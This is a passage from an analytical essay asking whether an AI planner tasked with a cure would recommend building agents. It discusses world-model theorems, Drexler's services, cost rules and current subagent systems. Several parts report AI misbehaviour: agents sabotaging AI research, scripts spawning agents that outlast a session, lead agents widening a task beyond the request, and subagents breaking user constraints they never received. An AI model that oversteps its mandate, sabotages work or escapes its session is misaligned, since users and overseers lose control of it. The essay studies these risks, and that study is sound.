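The post concedes that its claim may be trivial because it defines "planner" and "better" so broadly, but defends the definitions as a useful way to think about agency. It also considers a planner that keeps improving its planning forever and never acts on the goal. It answers that a planner should take direct steps whenever they are obvious. That exception covers the paperclip errand, where the direct step is to order from the shop.

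One reader pointed out that a table could in theory hold an optimal policy. A table cannot get better at planning, yet optimal policies still tend to seek power and stay in operation, so better planning may not be what these steps have in common. Another reader replied that anything that acts like a planner counts as one under the post's definition. This defends the claim but makes "planner" a very broad term, because the charity's 1,770 pages of printed responses would also be a planner, and printing another copy could count as making more planners.

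Another reader thought one could just as easily say that better planning serves resource acquisition as that resource acquisition serves better planning. This reader's most important objection for agent-building plans was that setting up more separate planners is probably a worse use of computers than adding planning capacity in some other form. The charity might do better to run its existing planner for longer than to build a second system. *P₂B* gives no way to tell which is better in a particular case. It makes delegation a natural option for the search to consider, which supports the argument's second premise better than its third.

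### What an adaptable executor has to know

Several theorems describe what an executor must have learned if it can cope with a wide range of circumstances or goals. They concern *world models*, which predict how an environment will change and how actions will affect it. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that a useful model can leave out most of reality and keep only what matters for its purpose.

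Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, considered an agent that knows what has changed in its environment and must make good decisions without retraining. They proved that if its decisions stay close to the best possible under a large enough set of changes, its policy contains an approximate causal model of everything in the environment that affects how well its decisions turn out. The model's error shrinks to zero as the decisions approach the best possible.

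*Robust agents learn causal world models* gives the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have had an unfamiliar treatment. The doctor cannot make random decisions to see what happens. To judge which patients are most at risk, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms. A forum post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, explains the intuition behind the paper's proof. An agent that keeps reaching its target despite disturbances must take account of whatever affects the target, whatever affects those things, and so on.

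The proof relies on strong assumptions. The agent must cope with changes to every variable in the environment, and its decisions must not alter that environment. The second condition holds for tasks such as diagnosis but would exclude most of a cure programme. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extended the result to agents whose actions do affect their surroundings, such as a robot moving around an industrial plant.

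Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a similar result for agents that can pursue many different goals in one environment. A goal here is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent's chance of reaching any of these goals must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Let P be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to some next state. Then anyone who can pose goals to the agent and watch its choices can estimate P with an error of at most

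√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

The method is to offer the agent bets. Suppose a laboratory agent succeeds if it either presses a red button and then gets at most k positive results from a hundred tests, or presses a green button and then gets more than k. A competent agent presses green when k is low and red when k is high. If it switches at around k = 30, an observer can infer from its choices alone that about 30% of tests come out positive.

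The bound is loose for short tasks. If P is one half and δ is 0.1, the error in the estimate of P recovered from an agent's policy can be as large as 0.25 when the agent manages goals of depth 10, but is at most about 0.07 at depth 100. Richens and colleagues also proved that the policy of an agent that is optimal only for immediate outcomes need not reveal anything about these probabilities. Such an agent does not need a world model, much as the technician with 30 entries on the wall does not need a theory of the disease.

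The proof assumes that the environment is finite, that its rules don't change, and that every state can be reached from every other. It also assumes that the agent sees the whole environment and never randomises. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption about competence, but the method still recovered a fairly accurate model. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) has since extended the theorem to agents that randomise or see only part of their environment, and to agents that can reach far fewer goals.

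An executor that could handle almost anything a disease presented would therefore have much general knowledge. Richens and Everitt also show that a causal model of an environment is enough to find good decisions for any other objective in it, with no further data. The charity's executor, though requested only to find a cure, would know enough to pursue many other goals in the same laboratory. But the theorems apply to broadly competent agents, and an executor built for one disease and one sequence of tests might not have that breadth.

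The theorems also establish less about the agent's workings than the papers' titles suggest. Richens and colleagues note that a policy can contain a world model without the agent using it to plan. According to *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026), the pieces of such a model in today's language-model agents are scattered across prompts, model weights, stored data, tools and controlling code, where they are hard to inspect or update. The theorems also don't show that a capable agent will have any particular goal.

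### How much initiative does a cure need?

An invented disease can easily be designed to need an adaptable executor, but whether a real one does depends on biology. *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, discusses whether an AI could cure Alzheimer's disease without persisting through obstacles, adapting its plans or devising its own experiments. Its answer is "Possibly", since a fairly simple drug might work and future systems may have better intuitions about drugs than people have. But a quick cure might instead require an AI substantially smarter than the best human biologists, and the page leaves open which is true.

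According to the page, curing cancer is more likely to need a deep understanding of human biology, though again it is hard to be sure. Ageing is the only case where the page seems to state with confidence that a cure would take a dogged, strategic and goal-oriented system. These are guesses, and the page offers no evidence about any of the three. They are still notable because the book generally argues that powerful AI would be extremely dangerous, so one might have expected its supporters to insist that every major cure needs an agent.

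In the ten-stage example, it is uncertain how many stages there are and how well anyone can predict the results. A fixed list of tests will find a cure if one of the charity's forty compounds works, but the list will be useless within a year if each result raises a question that nobody had thought of. The charity and its planner may not know which kind of disease they are dealing with until the research is under way.

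Even when the disease is of the harder kind, several kinds of executor could do the adapting. A team of biologists can read results and choose responses, and so can a narrow program like the one that sets prices, if the choices are regular enough. The charity could also go back to its planner after each result and ask only for the next step, or have an AI agent propose each response and a person approve it. Waiting for approval may ruin a trading program, but it does little harm when there are ten decisions to make and each stage lasts for months.

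Small differences in skill between these executors grow over a long programme. A team that is right 94% of the time at each stage gets through all ten stages about 54% of the time, compared with about 60% for an AI that is right 95% of the time. Ignoring cost, the planner would recommend whichever executor had the higher success rate, which here is the AI.

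## When a general agent is worth its cost

Whoever pays for the research will want to know what an executor costs and what it might do wrong, as well as how often it succeeds. For most tasks, a simpler executor is the better choice on cost and risk. If the charity needs to count the cells in ten thousand images, it can buy a program that counts cells, test it in an afternoon on images that a technician has already counted, and delete it when the job is finished. A general agent could count the cells too, but it would probably cost more and take longer to check, because it could also do many other things.

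### Services instead of an agent

The fullest version of this objection is the model of "comprehensive AI services" in the engineer Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). In this model, AI develops as a growing collection of services, such as translating a text or designing a molecule. One of the services is developing new ones, so when people need something that no existing system does, they use AI to make a system that does it. The collection can eventually cover everything a general agent could do, although no single system in it does everything. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* gives the example of a superintelligent Google Translate, which might handle complicated puns in hundreds of languages and would still be a translation app.

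Drexler argued that people value AI for the work it does, and no single task requires every ability an AI could have. A general agent would have to combine all those abilities in one opaque system, and he found the rewards for doing so "difficult to see". Developers can test components separately and reuse those that have worked elsewhere. They can also have independent systems compete or look for faults in each other's proposals.

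Drexler applies the same reasoning to developing a drug, which requires many skills coordinated over a long time. He thinks that merging the planning, decisions, laboratory work, reporting and auditing into one opaque process would be expensive and would only seem simpler. In the charity's case, one system could propose experiments and another criticise them. Scientists would choose among the proposals, a laboratory robot would run the experiments, and a further system would check the results. This arrangement can respond to the results, so it has much of the adaptability that a long research programme needs, and none of its parts pursues the cure by itself.

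Drexler also argued that stronger optimisation for a bounded task makes a system less dangerous, because a system optimised for one job wastes little effort on anything else. Such a component would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". His later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* similarly argues that because an assignment has a deadline and a budget, doing it well means using fewer resources.

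Drexler's point holds when time and money count in the score, but S, the probability of success, includes neither. If booking a second laboratory for ten years raises the chance of a cure by one in a million, the planner will book it. The point therefore applies to a request with a budget, which the charity could have made but didn't.

In *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything* (2025), Drexler does not expect capable AI to have drives of its own. Evolution selected whole organisms that survived and reproduced, so self-preservation underlies everything animals do. AI developers select parameters, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, for how well they perform tasks, and not for the model's own survival. Drexler compares this to breeding dogs or cattle. He expects this kind of selection to produce "responsive agency", meaning that a system applies its intelligence when somebody gives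 it a task or a role. Convergent instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources, follow only for systems that act on final goals, and a system can reason about a goal without acting on it. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* similarly concludes that the force of arguments about instrumental convergence depends on which goals an agent is likely to have and how rational it is.

All this supports the assumption, already made in the argument about planners, that the planner wants nothing. It is less reassuring about the agent in the plan. Drexler allows that goal-directed behaviour can come from particular choices, including designs that keep a goal in place over time, and an agent that the charity builds to pursue a cure for ten years would be designed that way. In 2019 he had already conceded that comprehensive services would include the service of building dangerous agents. He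 saw no "bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and thought people would probably build a general agent unless somebody prevented it, because so many want to. His model gives the charity good reasons to reject a plan that involves building an agent, but it doesn't show that the planner wouldn't propose one.

A critic can also object that if planning a cure takes broad, original thinking, the planning service has to be capable of it, however narrow the laboratory robots are. Drexler accepts this, since services that divide the labour can still be highly competent. His safeguards are to limit each system's role and have other systems check it. The planning service may be brilliant, but it only makes proposals. This is close to Karnofsky's tool, with better review, and the reviewers may still receive a proposal to build an agent.

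Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler thought his model fitted reality quite well, although language models had turned out very differently from anything he had expected. That difference matters because one language model can translate, write code and plan experiments, so a developer may find it easier to use a general model for a narrow job than to build a specialized one.

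### A rule for adding an agent

The objection can be written as a simple rule. Let p₀ be the chance of success without the agent and p₁ the chance with it. Let V be the value of success, C the extra cost of the agent and H its expected harm, which is the probability of harm multiplied by its size. The agent is worth adding when

(p₁ − p₀)V > C + H.

Suppose the charity's research team has a 0.90 chance of finding the cure, and a general agent would raise it to 0.93. Success is worth 1,000 units, the agent costs 10, and there is a 1% chance that it causes harm of size L. The agent adds 0.03 × 1,000 = 30 units of expected value, minus its cost of 10 and an expected harm of 0.01L. It is worth using only if L is below 2,000, or twice the value of the cure. A botched order of reagents would do far less harm than that. If the agent could cause a disaster a thousand times as bad as the cure is good,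 the chance of disaster would have to be below 1 in 50,000.

Under this rule, the gain from using an agent can never exceed (1 − p₀)V, because the chance of success cannot rise above 1. This is why the objection is so persuasive for everyday tasks. If a shop delivers paperclips on time in 999 cases out of 1,000, and a delivery is worth 1,000 units, an agent can add at most one unit. An agent that costs 10 units would not be worth using even if it were perfectly safe. If curing a disease is also worth 1,000 units, and the best plan without an agent has a 20% chance of success, an agent could add up to 800 units, so even a risky one might still be worth using. The case for an agent is therefore strongest for the hardest tasks, which are also the ones where it would need the most knowledge and freedom.

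A fair comparison also accounts for what else the money could buy. Suppose the charity could spend the same 10 units on two more biologists and raise the chance of success to 0.92. The agent is then only one percentage point better than the biologists, for the same price. That point is worth 10 units, so L has to be below 1,000.

But if the planner's score leaves out harm, the planner will recommend any agent that raises the probability of success by more than one percentage point, whatever the value of L, because a one-point gain offsets the cost of 10. If the score also leaves out cost, an increase from 0.90 to 0.9001 is enough. Drexler could accept every number in the example and still reject the agent, because he weighs the cost and harm that the score leaves out.

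### What the charity asks for

The charity's choice of request can matter as much as the numbers. Suppose it has three ways to run the research, with these invented figures:

| Executor | Chance of a cure | Cost | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract laboratory with existing software | 0.80 | 20 | 9 |
| Research team | 0.90 | 40 | 8 |
| Research team with a general agent | 0.93 | 50 | 5 |

If the charity asks for the plan most likely to work, the planner recommends the agent. It also recommends the agent if the charity asks for the fastest plan, since the agent saves at least three years.

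A request for the cheapest plan must set a minimum chance of success, because otherwise the cheapest plan is to do nothing. With a minimum of 0.75, the planner chooses the contract laboratory. With a minimum of 0.92, only the plan with the agent qualifies, so the planner chooses the same plan as it would if asked for the most certain one.

If the charity asks for any plan that meets a standard of 0.75, all three qualify. The request gives the planner no reason to prefer one to another, and a planner that stops at the first acceptable plan might find the one with the agent first.

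The last bit of performance in an AI model can be expensive. Martindale (2026), in *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold*, reported that mid-tier models deliver 90% of the capability of the flagship models at one-sixth of the price. A buyer who wants a good enough model will usually take the cheaper one, while a buyer who cares only about the best result pays six times as much to get the remaining tenth. Both kinds of model can run as agents, so these prices help a buyer decide how much capability to buy, but not whether they need an agent.

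The charity could also ask for the plan most likely to work within a budget of 45 units. This would exclude the agent, but only until agents became cheap enough to fit the budget.

### Training a model and starting a copy

"Build an agent" can mean training a new AI model or, at far lower cost, starting a copy of an existing model and giving it instructions and access to tools.

Almost no one can afford to train a frontier model. *Our latest work*, a page from the AI trends research group Epoch AI, reports that the developer Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These figures cover all of the company's computing rather than a single model, but they indicate the scale of frontier development. *AI's great compression* (Buntz, 2025), a summary of Stanford University's annual AI Index, reports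 that the computing used in the largest training runs was still growing exponentially, while the price of running a model at a given level of performance had fallen more than 280-fold in 18 months.

Under the cost rule, if training a new model costs 5,000 units and a cure is worth 1,000, no improvement in the chance of a cure can justify the training. A company can justify the same expense by spreading it over many users. Drexler makes this point about self-driving cars: one central training process serves a whole fleet, so the cost per car shrinks as the fleet grows. The charity only has to pay to use a model that somebody else has trained.

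That use is becoming much cheaper. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises Epoch AI's measurements of the lowest price for reaching a given score on five standard tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess. That price has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025 OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science at an average cost of 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents a question. For a research agent that has to answer 100,000 questions of that difficulty, the bill would have been $30,000 with o3 and $40 with GPT-5.6 Luna.

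At such prices, the number of agents can grow very large without anyone training a new model. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper estimate of nearly two billion AI agents that could soon exist, assuming they run on cheap models.

The 13-fold figure may not apply directly to the charity's agent. The price of a given level of performance falls 75-fold a year when that level is new, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, also found a fast decline, of five- to tenfold a year, but they point out that much of the progress on advanced tests has come from using more expensive models. A planner maximizing its chance of success would want the best model available, which may stay expensive even as last year's becomes almost free.

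Roodman and Bye call test scores an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. One reader of their article suggested tracking the price of completed and checked work, including failed attempts, verification software and the person who signs off the results, and expected this price to fall much more slowly. Another reader suspected that AI companies' losses were subsidising their customers. The first point matters more here because checking was part of the original objection to using an agent.

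In the earlier example, a 13-fold fall would cut the agent's cost from 10 units to about 0.8 in a year, and the harm the charity could tolerate would rise from 2,000 to about 2,900. If half of the original cost were human checking that got no cheaper, the limit would rise only to about 2,460. Even an agent that cost nothing would be worth using only if L were below 3,000, because the gain is still 30 units and the chance of harm is still 1%. Falling prices therefore remove much of the objection that agents cost too much, but not the objection that they might do harm.

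Cheaper computing also lowers the cost of the alternatives. Drexler's services can run on the same cheap models, so narrow programs and systems that check other systems become cheaper too. The change in relative cost is mainly between AI and people, whose wages do not fall 13-fold in a year. Asking for the cheapest plan is therefore less cautious than it looks. If an agent working alone had the same 0.80 chance as the contract laboratory and cost 15 units, the charity's cheapest acceptable plan would be to use the agent.

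### Plans that the search misses

An incomplete search is much more likely to miss the enormous plan for training a new frontier model than the one-line plan for starting a copy of an existing one.

The planner also has to judge correctly that the agent-building plan is better. Suppose its estimates of the chance of success have independent errors with a standard deviation of five percentage points. It will rank the research team above the team with the agent about one time in three, even though the agent raises the chance of success from 90% to 93%.

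Errors of this kind can just as easily favour an agent. If the agent lowered the chance to 0.87, the same planner would still recommend it about one time in three. Searching through hundreds of agent designs makes this worse, because the planner has probably overrated the design with the highest estimate. An imperfect planner is therefore less predictable than a perfect one, but not clearly less likely to propose an agent. The errors matter less when the true gain from an agent is large, as it might be for a disease that no team is likely to cure.

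### Whether a builder can trust what it builds

An agent working for the charity might consider building a more capable agent to finish the job. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib argues that it would have good reason not to. He takes the standard argument that a highly capable AI would endanger people and applies it to an AI considering whether to build one. Like a human developer, that AI would face the problem of *alignment*, which means making an AI pursue the goals its maker intends.

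Salib imagines a paperclip-making system, AI1, that could build a more capable AI2. If AI1 tells AI2 to collect steel, AI2 may dismantle the computers that AI1 runs on. Giving AI2 the same goal may not help, because if each system gets credit only for the paperclips it makes, AI1 has built a stronger competitor. AI1 could avoid this by connecting both systems to a single score, but training a system on a score does not guarantee that the system will care about it.

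Salib cites an experiment in which an AI earned rewards for opening chests with keys. There were always more chests than keys during training, so it learned to collect every key. In a new environment with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting useless keys before opening the last chest. AI1 might likewise have learned to value bending metal, while AI2 discovers that casting makes more paperclips and comes to value casting. AI2 would then be an improvement by the original score but a disaster by AI1's own values. To pass on its real goals, AI1 would have to locate them among billions of parameters, which human researchers also struggle to do.

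The argument is weaker for exact copying, the easiest way to build an agent. A copy needs no new training, so its goals are identical. Salib answers that a goal such as "maximise the metal that AI1 bends" may refer to the system that has it, in which case each copy wants the metal for itself. He adds that large groups of agents can behave in ways no member intended. Both are possible, but copies that all want the charity to find a cure, regardless of who finds it, have no reason to compete. Salib also considers it relatively low-risk to run the same system on faster hardware, although he thinks a great increase in speed could change its priorities.

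Salib argues that whether an AI refrains from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger of doing so, and aligning the result. He expects recognition to come first, since the AI need only be aware of its own goals and how a cleverer system's might differ. He expects alignment to come last, because there seem to be many more ways to make a capable AI than one that is also aligned. An AI that could improve itself would then wait until it had solved alignment. Salib predicted that progress would level off around human ability, at least if the decision were left to AIs.

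*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, another page from the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives the more usual view that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, because being smarter helps with almost any aim. Salib accepts this benefit but argues that the risk may outweigh it, so restating the benefit doesn't refute him. An AI with a very simple goal may face less risk, since it could more easily check that a successor shares the goal, or make small changes that it can prove safe. An AI might also improve itself gradually and undo the changes if its values began to shift, but Salib replies that the changed system would want to keep its new values.

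A reply in the forum discussion *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively* grants that an AI may have trouble creating a more powerful one that shares its values, but points out that this need not stop AIs from being used to improve AI. If they become able to do this work, their makers will have them do it, and in some ways this has already begun. An AI's reluctance would then matter only if it could refuse or sabotage the work. Salib suggests that AIs might sabotage it by corrupting researchers' data or adding bugs to their code.

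For the charity's planner, the most important part of Salib's paper is a footnote that excludes tool-like systems with no model of their own goals. In it, Salib warns that people might use such systems to improve AI and calls this a serious danger. The planner has no goals for a more capable agent to threaten, so it has no motive to avoid recommending one. It would still avoid an agent that put the cure at risk. If there were a 5% chance that the agent would abandon the research for another goal, the plan's chance of success would fall from 0.93 to about 0.88, and the planner would recommend the research team, at 0.90, instead. If the agent would change its goal only after delivering the cure, the chance of success would stay at 0.93 and the planner would still recommend the agent.

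## How current AI systems delegate to subagents and scripts

Some AI products now routinely start other agents. When a programmer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to change how a website shows old versions of a page, it may start a second agent to search the code, wait for the answer and then make the change itself. Unlike the charity's planner, Claude Code carries out its own plans, which makes it an agent. But experience with such products is still relevant to two premises of the argument: that a plan with an agent in it can succeed more often than one without, and that a planner's limits may not apply to what it creates.

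### From a request to a merged result

Suppose the charity asks one of these products which of its forty compounds other laboratories have already tested. A lead model receives the request along with a set of tools, one of which starts a subagent. The lead might divide the compounds into four groups of ten and write instructions for each group. The harness, the ordinary software that runs the model and carries out its tool calls, then starts four subagents. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, each subagent works in its own context window (the text a model can take into account at one time), with its own standing instructions, and returns only a summary. The lead reads the four summaries. If two conflict about a compound, the lead may start a fifth subagent to check. Then it writes one answer for the charity.

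Separate context windows are a major reason to use subagents. Four subagents may read hundreds of papers between them, while the lead agent has to fit only four short reports in its own context window.

The lead agent usually writes the subagents' instructions without help from the user. The programmer Simon Willison published an example in which Claude Code needed to find the code that displayed changes between versions of a chapter on a blog. It told its subagent to look for four kinds of code, named the directories to search and suggested search terms such as "revision" and "compare". Willison thought that models generally wrote good prompts for themselves.

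Some pieces of a job cannot start until others are finished. In an example from UT Austin teaching slides, agents on a small software project can write the parser, documentation and benchmarks at the same time once the interface is ready, but the integration tests have to wait for the parser and documentation. If the lead starts the tests too early, an agent has to guess at code that is still changing. As a rule of thumb, Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* recommends subagents for tasks that involve exploring ten or more files or have at least three independent pieces.

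Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* advises developers to let the lead agent carry on with other work while its subagents run. This shortens coding tasks on average at similar quality and cost, although the model often waits anyway. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) describes a newer arrangement in which a lead delegates to several teammates that also coordinate with each other. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools, with a clear input and output, but have trouble when they have to deal with each other as long-lived equals.

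In 2023, AutoGPT, an open-source predecessor of these products, ran a language model in a loop. The model wrote its own list of tasks and tried to complete them, but often made no progress.

### Scripts and saved agents

An agent that can type commands into a computer can also delegate by writing a program. If the charity's agent has to sort 10,000 trial reports by disease, it can write a twenty-line script that sends each report to a language model and saves the answer. This is close to the paperclip script in Veedrac's story, except that the imaginary model had to make up the command for calling itself, while a real agent can look it up.

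A script of this kind is a fixed plan that includes calls to a model. It uses little compute and treats every report the same way, even those that need different handling. If 600 of the reports are blank scans, a subagent might notice and tell the lead, but the script will file 600 meaningless answers unless its author added a check for blanks.

Scripts can also outlast the session in which an agent wrote them. Ordinary operating systems can run a command every night, so the agent could schedule the same sorting for new reports. If the command starts a model with tools, it creates a new agent each night, with instructions that an earlier agent wrote. This continues until somebody removes the command, the account runs out of money or the computer breaks down.

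Claude Code can also save agents for later use. A user describes the subagent they want, and Claude writes a text file with a name, a description, a list of tools, a choice of model and a system prompt, which is the agent's standing instructions. Anthropic tells users to check that the file matches their request. A subagent saved in the user's personal folder is available in every project on that machine. Building an agent this way takes about a page of text, so a search can easily find this step and a reader can easily miss it in a long plan.

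### When more agents help

One of the best-known results in favour of delegation comes from Anthropic's June 2025 post *How we built our multi-agent research system*, which describes the company's Research feature. According to a summary by ZenML, a company that makes software for machine-learning engineers, a lead agent running Claude Opus 4 coordinated subagents running the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, which searched for information in parallel. In Anthropic's internal tests of research tasks, this team outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. The gain is relative, so if the single agent had scored 40 points, the team would have scored about 76.

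The team used about 15 times as many tokens (the words and pieces of words that models read and write) as an ordinary chat. Token use explained 80% of the variation in performance, which suggests that much of the gain came from doing more work. A single agent with the same budget might have closed part of the gap, but it would have had to fit everything it found into one context window. The post changed the mind of Willison (2025), who had seen little reason to run several prompts in parallel when one careful prompt usually produced something useful.

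*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) reports a fairer test of teamwork, in which single agents and teams had the same tools, prompts and computing. It compared single agents with four kinds of team: those with a lead, those whose members conferred as equals, those whose members worked without any contact, and those that mixed these designs. The experiments covered 260 configurations on six benchmarks, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. On a test of financial analysis, which divides easily into separate pieces, a team with a lead did about 80% better than a single agent. On a planning test where each step depended on the steps before it, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent.

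With a fixed computing budget, every message between agents uses computing that could have gone into the task. That is worthwhile when several agents can make progress at once, but in a sequential task the messages mostly pass along information that another agent already had.

The invented ten-stage cure programme is a sequential task, because the right response at each stage depends on all the results so far. If ten agents each handled one stage, they would spend most of the programme waiting, and the agent at stage seven would know the first six results only through summaries. More agents could still help within a stage, for example by searching the literature or analysing the same data independently. The experiments are therefore a reason for the charity to want one executor that follows the whole programme, with helpers for work that can be split up. They don't show whether that executor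 should be an AI or a team of biologists.

Adding agents also brings smaller returns as a team grows. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) takes its title from a classic book which argued that adding people to a late software project makes it later. In tests of building web applications, token use per agent fell as the team grew to about eight agents, then rose. This is an odd measure of efficiency because total use can rise while use per agent falls. If four agents use 100,000 tokens each and eight use 60,000 each, use per agent falls by 40%, but the total rises from 400,000 to 480,000. The measure also leaves out the quality of the finished software.

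Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) reports that, in comparisons across several companies' systems, a single agent with "skills" (sets of instructions it loads only when needed) frequently gave better results than a team of subagents, often with less delay and at a lower cost per task. One company used about a dozen specialist subagents in a service for its customers, and found that they slowed the service down and made it hard to keep the tone consistent. Cornelißen's *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026) reports that another company measured roughly double the speed after going back to one agent.

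Anthropic does not name these customers, and its examples are all cases where a change helped. But Anthropic sells tokens, so it has little commercial reason to exaggerate the benefits of using fewer tokens. It still recommends subagents when one agent's context gets too full, when several tasks can run in parallel, or when a single agent struggles to choose among its tools. In its experience, companies too often give each department its own subagent, so the system copies the organisation chart.

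Under the earlier rule for adding an agent, a team of twelve agents would rarely be worth using for a customer who only wants to return a pair of shoes.

### A thousand agents on one proof

The largest successes so far have come in mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Andrew Wiles proved it in 1995, in 129 pages. Mathematicians had long wanted a version in a language such as Lean, so that a computer could check every step, and in September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete one. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude worked largely autonomously for 11 days, wrote 13 million lines and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems.

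*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that dozens of agents took part in the work, with some direction from a researcher. The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The solution was Prove2Me, a platform that linked each statement to the smaller statements it depended on. An agent could split a hard statement into parts, and other agents could look up which parts were ready to prove. Each proof had its own file, so agents could work in parallel without editing the same text.

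Anthropic then ran a second experiment, with 1,000 agents and without Prove2Me or a researcher to steer them. The agents received 60 statements to prove, which were the theorem and 59 milestones on the way to it. They also received a one-sentence sketch of the classical route and 47 lemmas (minor results) that the earlier project had proved. One lead agent was told to divide the problem and assign the parts, and the other 999 were helpers. They used a shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work. A grader checked each submitted proof.

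This team finished in 28.7 hours, about a ninth of the time the September project took. It used about two billion output tokens, a third as many as the earlier project and two million per agent, and its proof was a seventh of the length. It is unclear how much of the difference came from the larger team, because the agents also ran a newer model and could build on lemmas from the first project. But the run shows that a team of this size can work together for more than a day with fairly ordinary tools. Hardware was a harder limit for a while. When the agents shared one machine, more than half of the runs with 100 agents had to stop or restart because they ran out of memory, disk space or processing power.

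Another company, Axiom, took on the much longer proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The classification lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and its original proof fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days and produced a complete Lean version of about 43.1 million lines. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, shows the initial blueprint they gave the agents, which had 108 milestones. Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) adds that the project consisted of about 380 smaller tasks.

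The published proof was a sort of plan, and it did not work exactly as written. Axiom had to resolve 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record. In the most serious case, a published argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem had a gap, and the project needed a different route and a new theorem to get round it. Huxiu reports that the group theorists Lyons and Solomon helped with the repair, which built on Solomon's 1976 work. A program that only translated the articles line by line would have stopped at the gap. This illustrates the earlier point that an executor, in this case a mixture of people and AI agents, needs to adapt when it meets something its plan did not anticipate.

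Formal proofs suit large teams of agents unusually well because the work divides into thousands of pieces, and Lean rejects a faulty proof within minutes, before other agents can build on it. In the charity's research, a mistaken conclusion about one compound might go unnoticed for a year until an experiment contradicted it, and by then other agents could have based a lot of work on it. The success of 1,000 agents on Fermat's Last Theorem is therefore better evidence of what delegation could do for the checkable parts of a cure programme, such as data analysis, than for the programme as a whole.

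### What a subagent doesn't hear

Because a subagent starts with a fresh context window, it gets its information about the task only from its instructions and tools. Suppose the charity tells the lead not to use samples from donors who have withdrawn consent. The lead asks a subagent to find which samples responded to compound 12. Unless the lead passes on the rule, the subagent may use the forbidden samples, and its summary may not mention where the results came from. The lead could then break the charity's rule without either agent deciding to.

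Cornelißen writes that every handover between agents is a summary, and that summaries lose details. Anthropic reported that short instructions caused trouble in its own research system, where early versions of the lead agent gave subagents instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent looked into the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. Anthropic responded by having the lead agent give each subagent a clear objective, a format for its answer and the boundaries of its task.

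A single agent working for a long time has a similar problem. When its context window fills up, the harness may replace the conversation so far with a summary for the agent to continue from. Anthropic warns that summaries written by a developer's own software can drop constraints, decisions or exact details. It suggests telling the model to preserve anything the user asked for, ruled out or set as a boundary, "stated exactly". *P₂B* treated an agent's future self and a subagent as two options for handing on a problem, and in current systems both depend on a written note to learn what the user wanted.

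A lead may also add to a task before passing it on. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 can widen a task's scope by including steps that nobody requested or by applying its own judgement about what the task should be. If the charity asks for a list of suppliers and the lead decides to get quotations too, it may tell a subagent to "contact these suppliers and ask for prices". The subagent has never seen the original request, so it cannot tell that this instruction goes beyond it.

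A developer can give each subagent its own list of tools, so that one which reviews code can read files but not change them. Anthropic considers this a good reason to use subagents. In Claude Code, however, a subagent whose definition leaves out the list gets all the main agent's tools, according to Anthropic. By default, then, a subagent may be able to do something without knowing a reason not to, because it learns that reason only if the main agent writes it down.

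The experiment with 1,000 agents shows a way to avoid this. Each agent ran in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, with no internet access and only a gateway that passed requests to the model, the shared code and the database. A separate program checked every command and file edit before it ran, and another reviewed the agents' actions afterwards. These limits were built into the software around the agents and applied to all of them, so the lead did not have to explain them to its 999 helpers.

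This bears on the sixth premise, that the planner's limits need not apply to the agent it creates. A limit built into the harness covers every agent the harness runs, including those started by other agents, but a limit that exists only in one agent's instructions or training doesn't cover another agent unless somebody copies it. The charity's planner is harmless mainly because its software has no way to act. If people start the agent on a different computer with a purchasing account, that limit doesn't apply to it.

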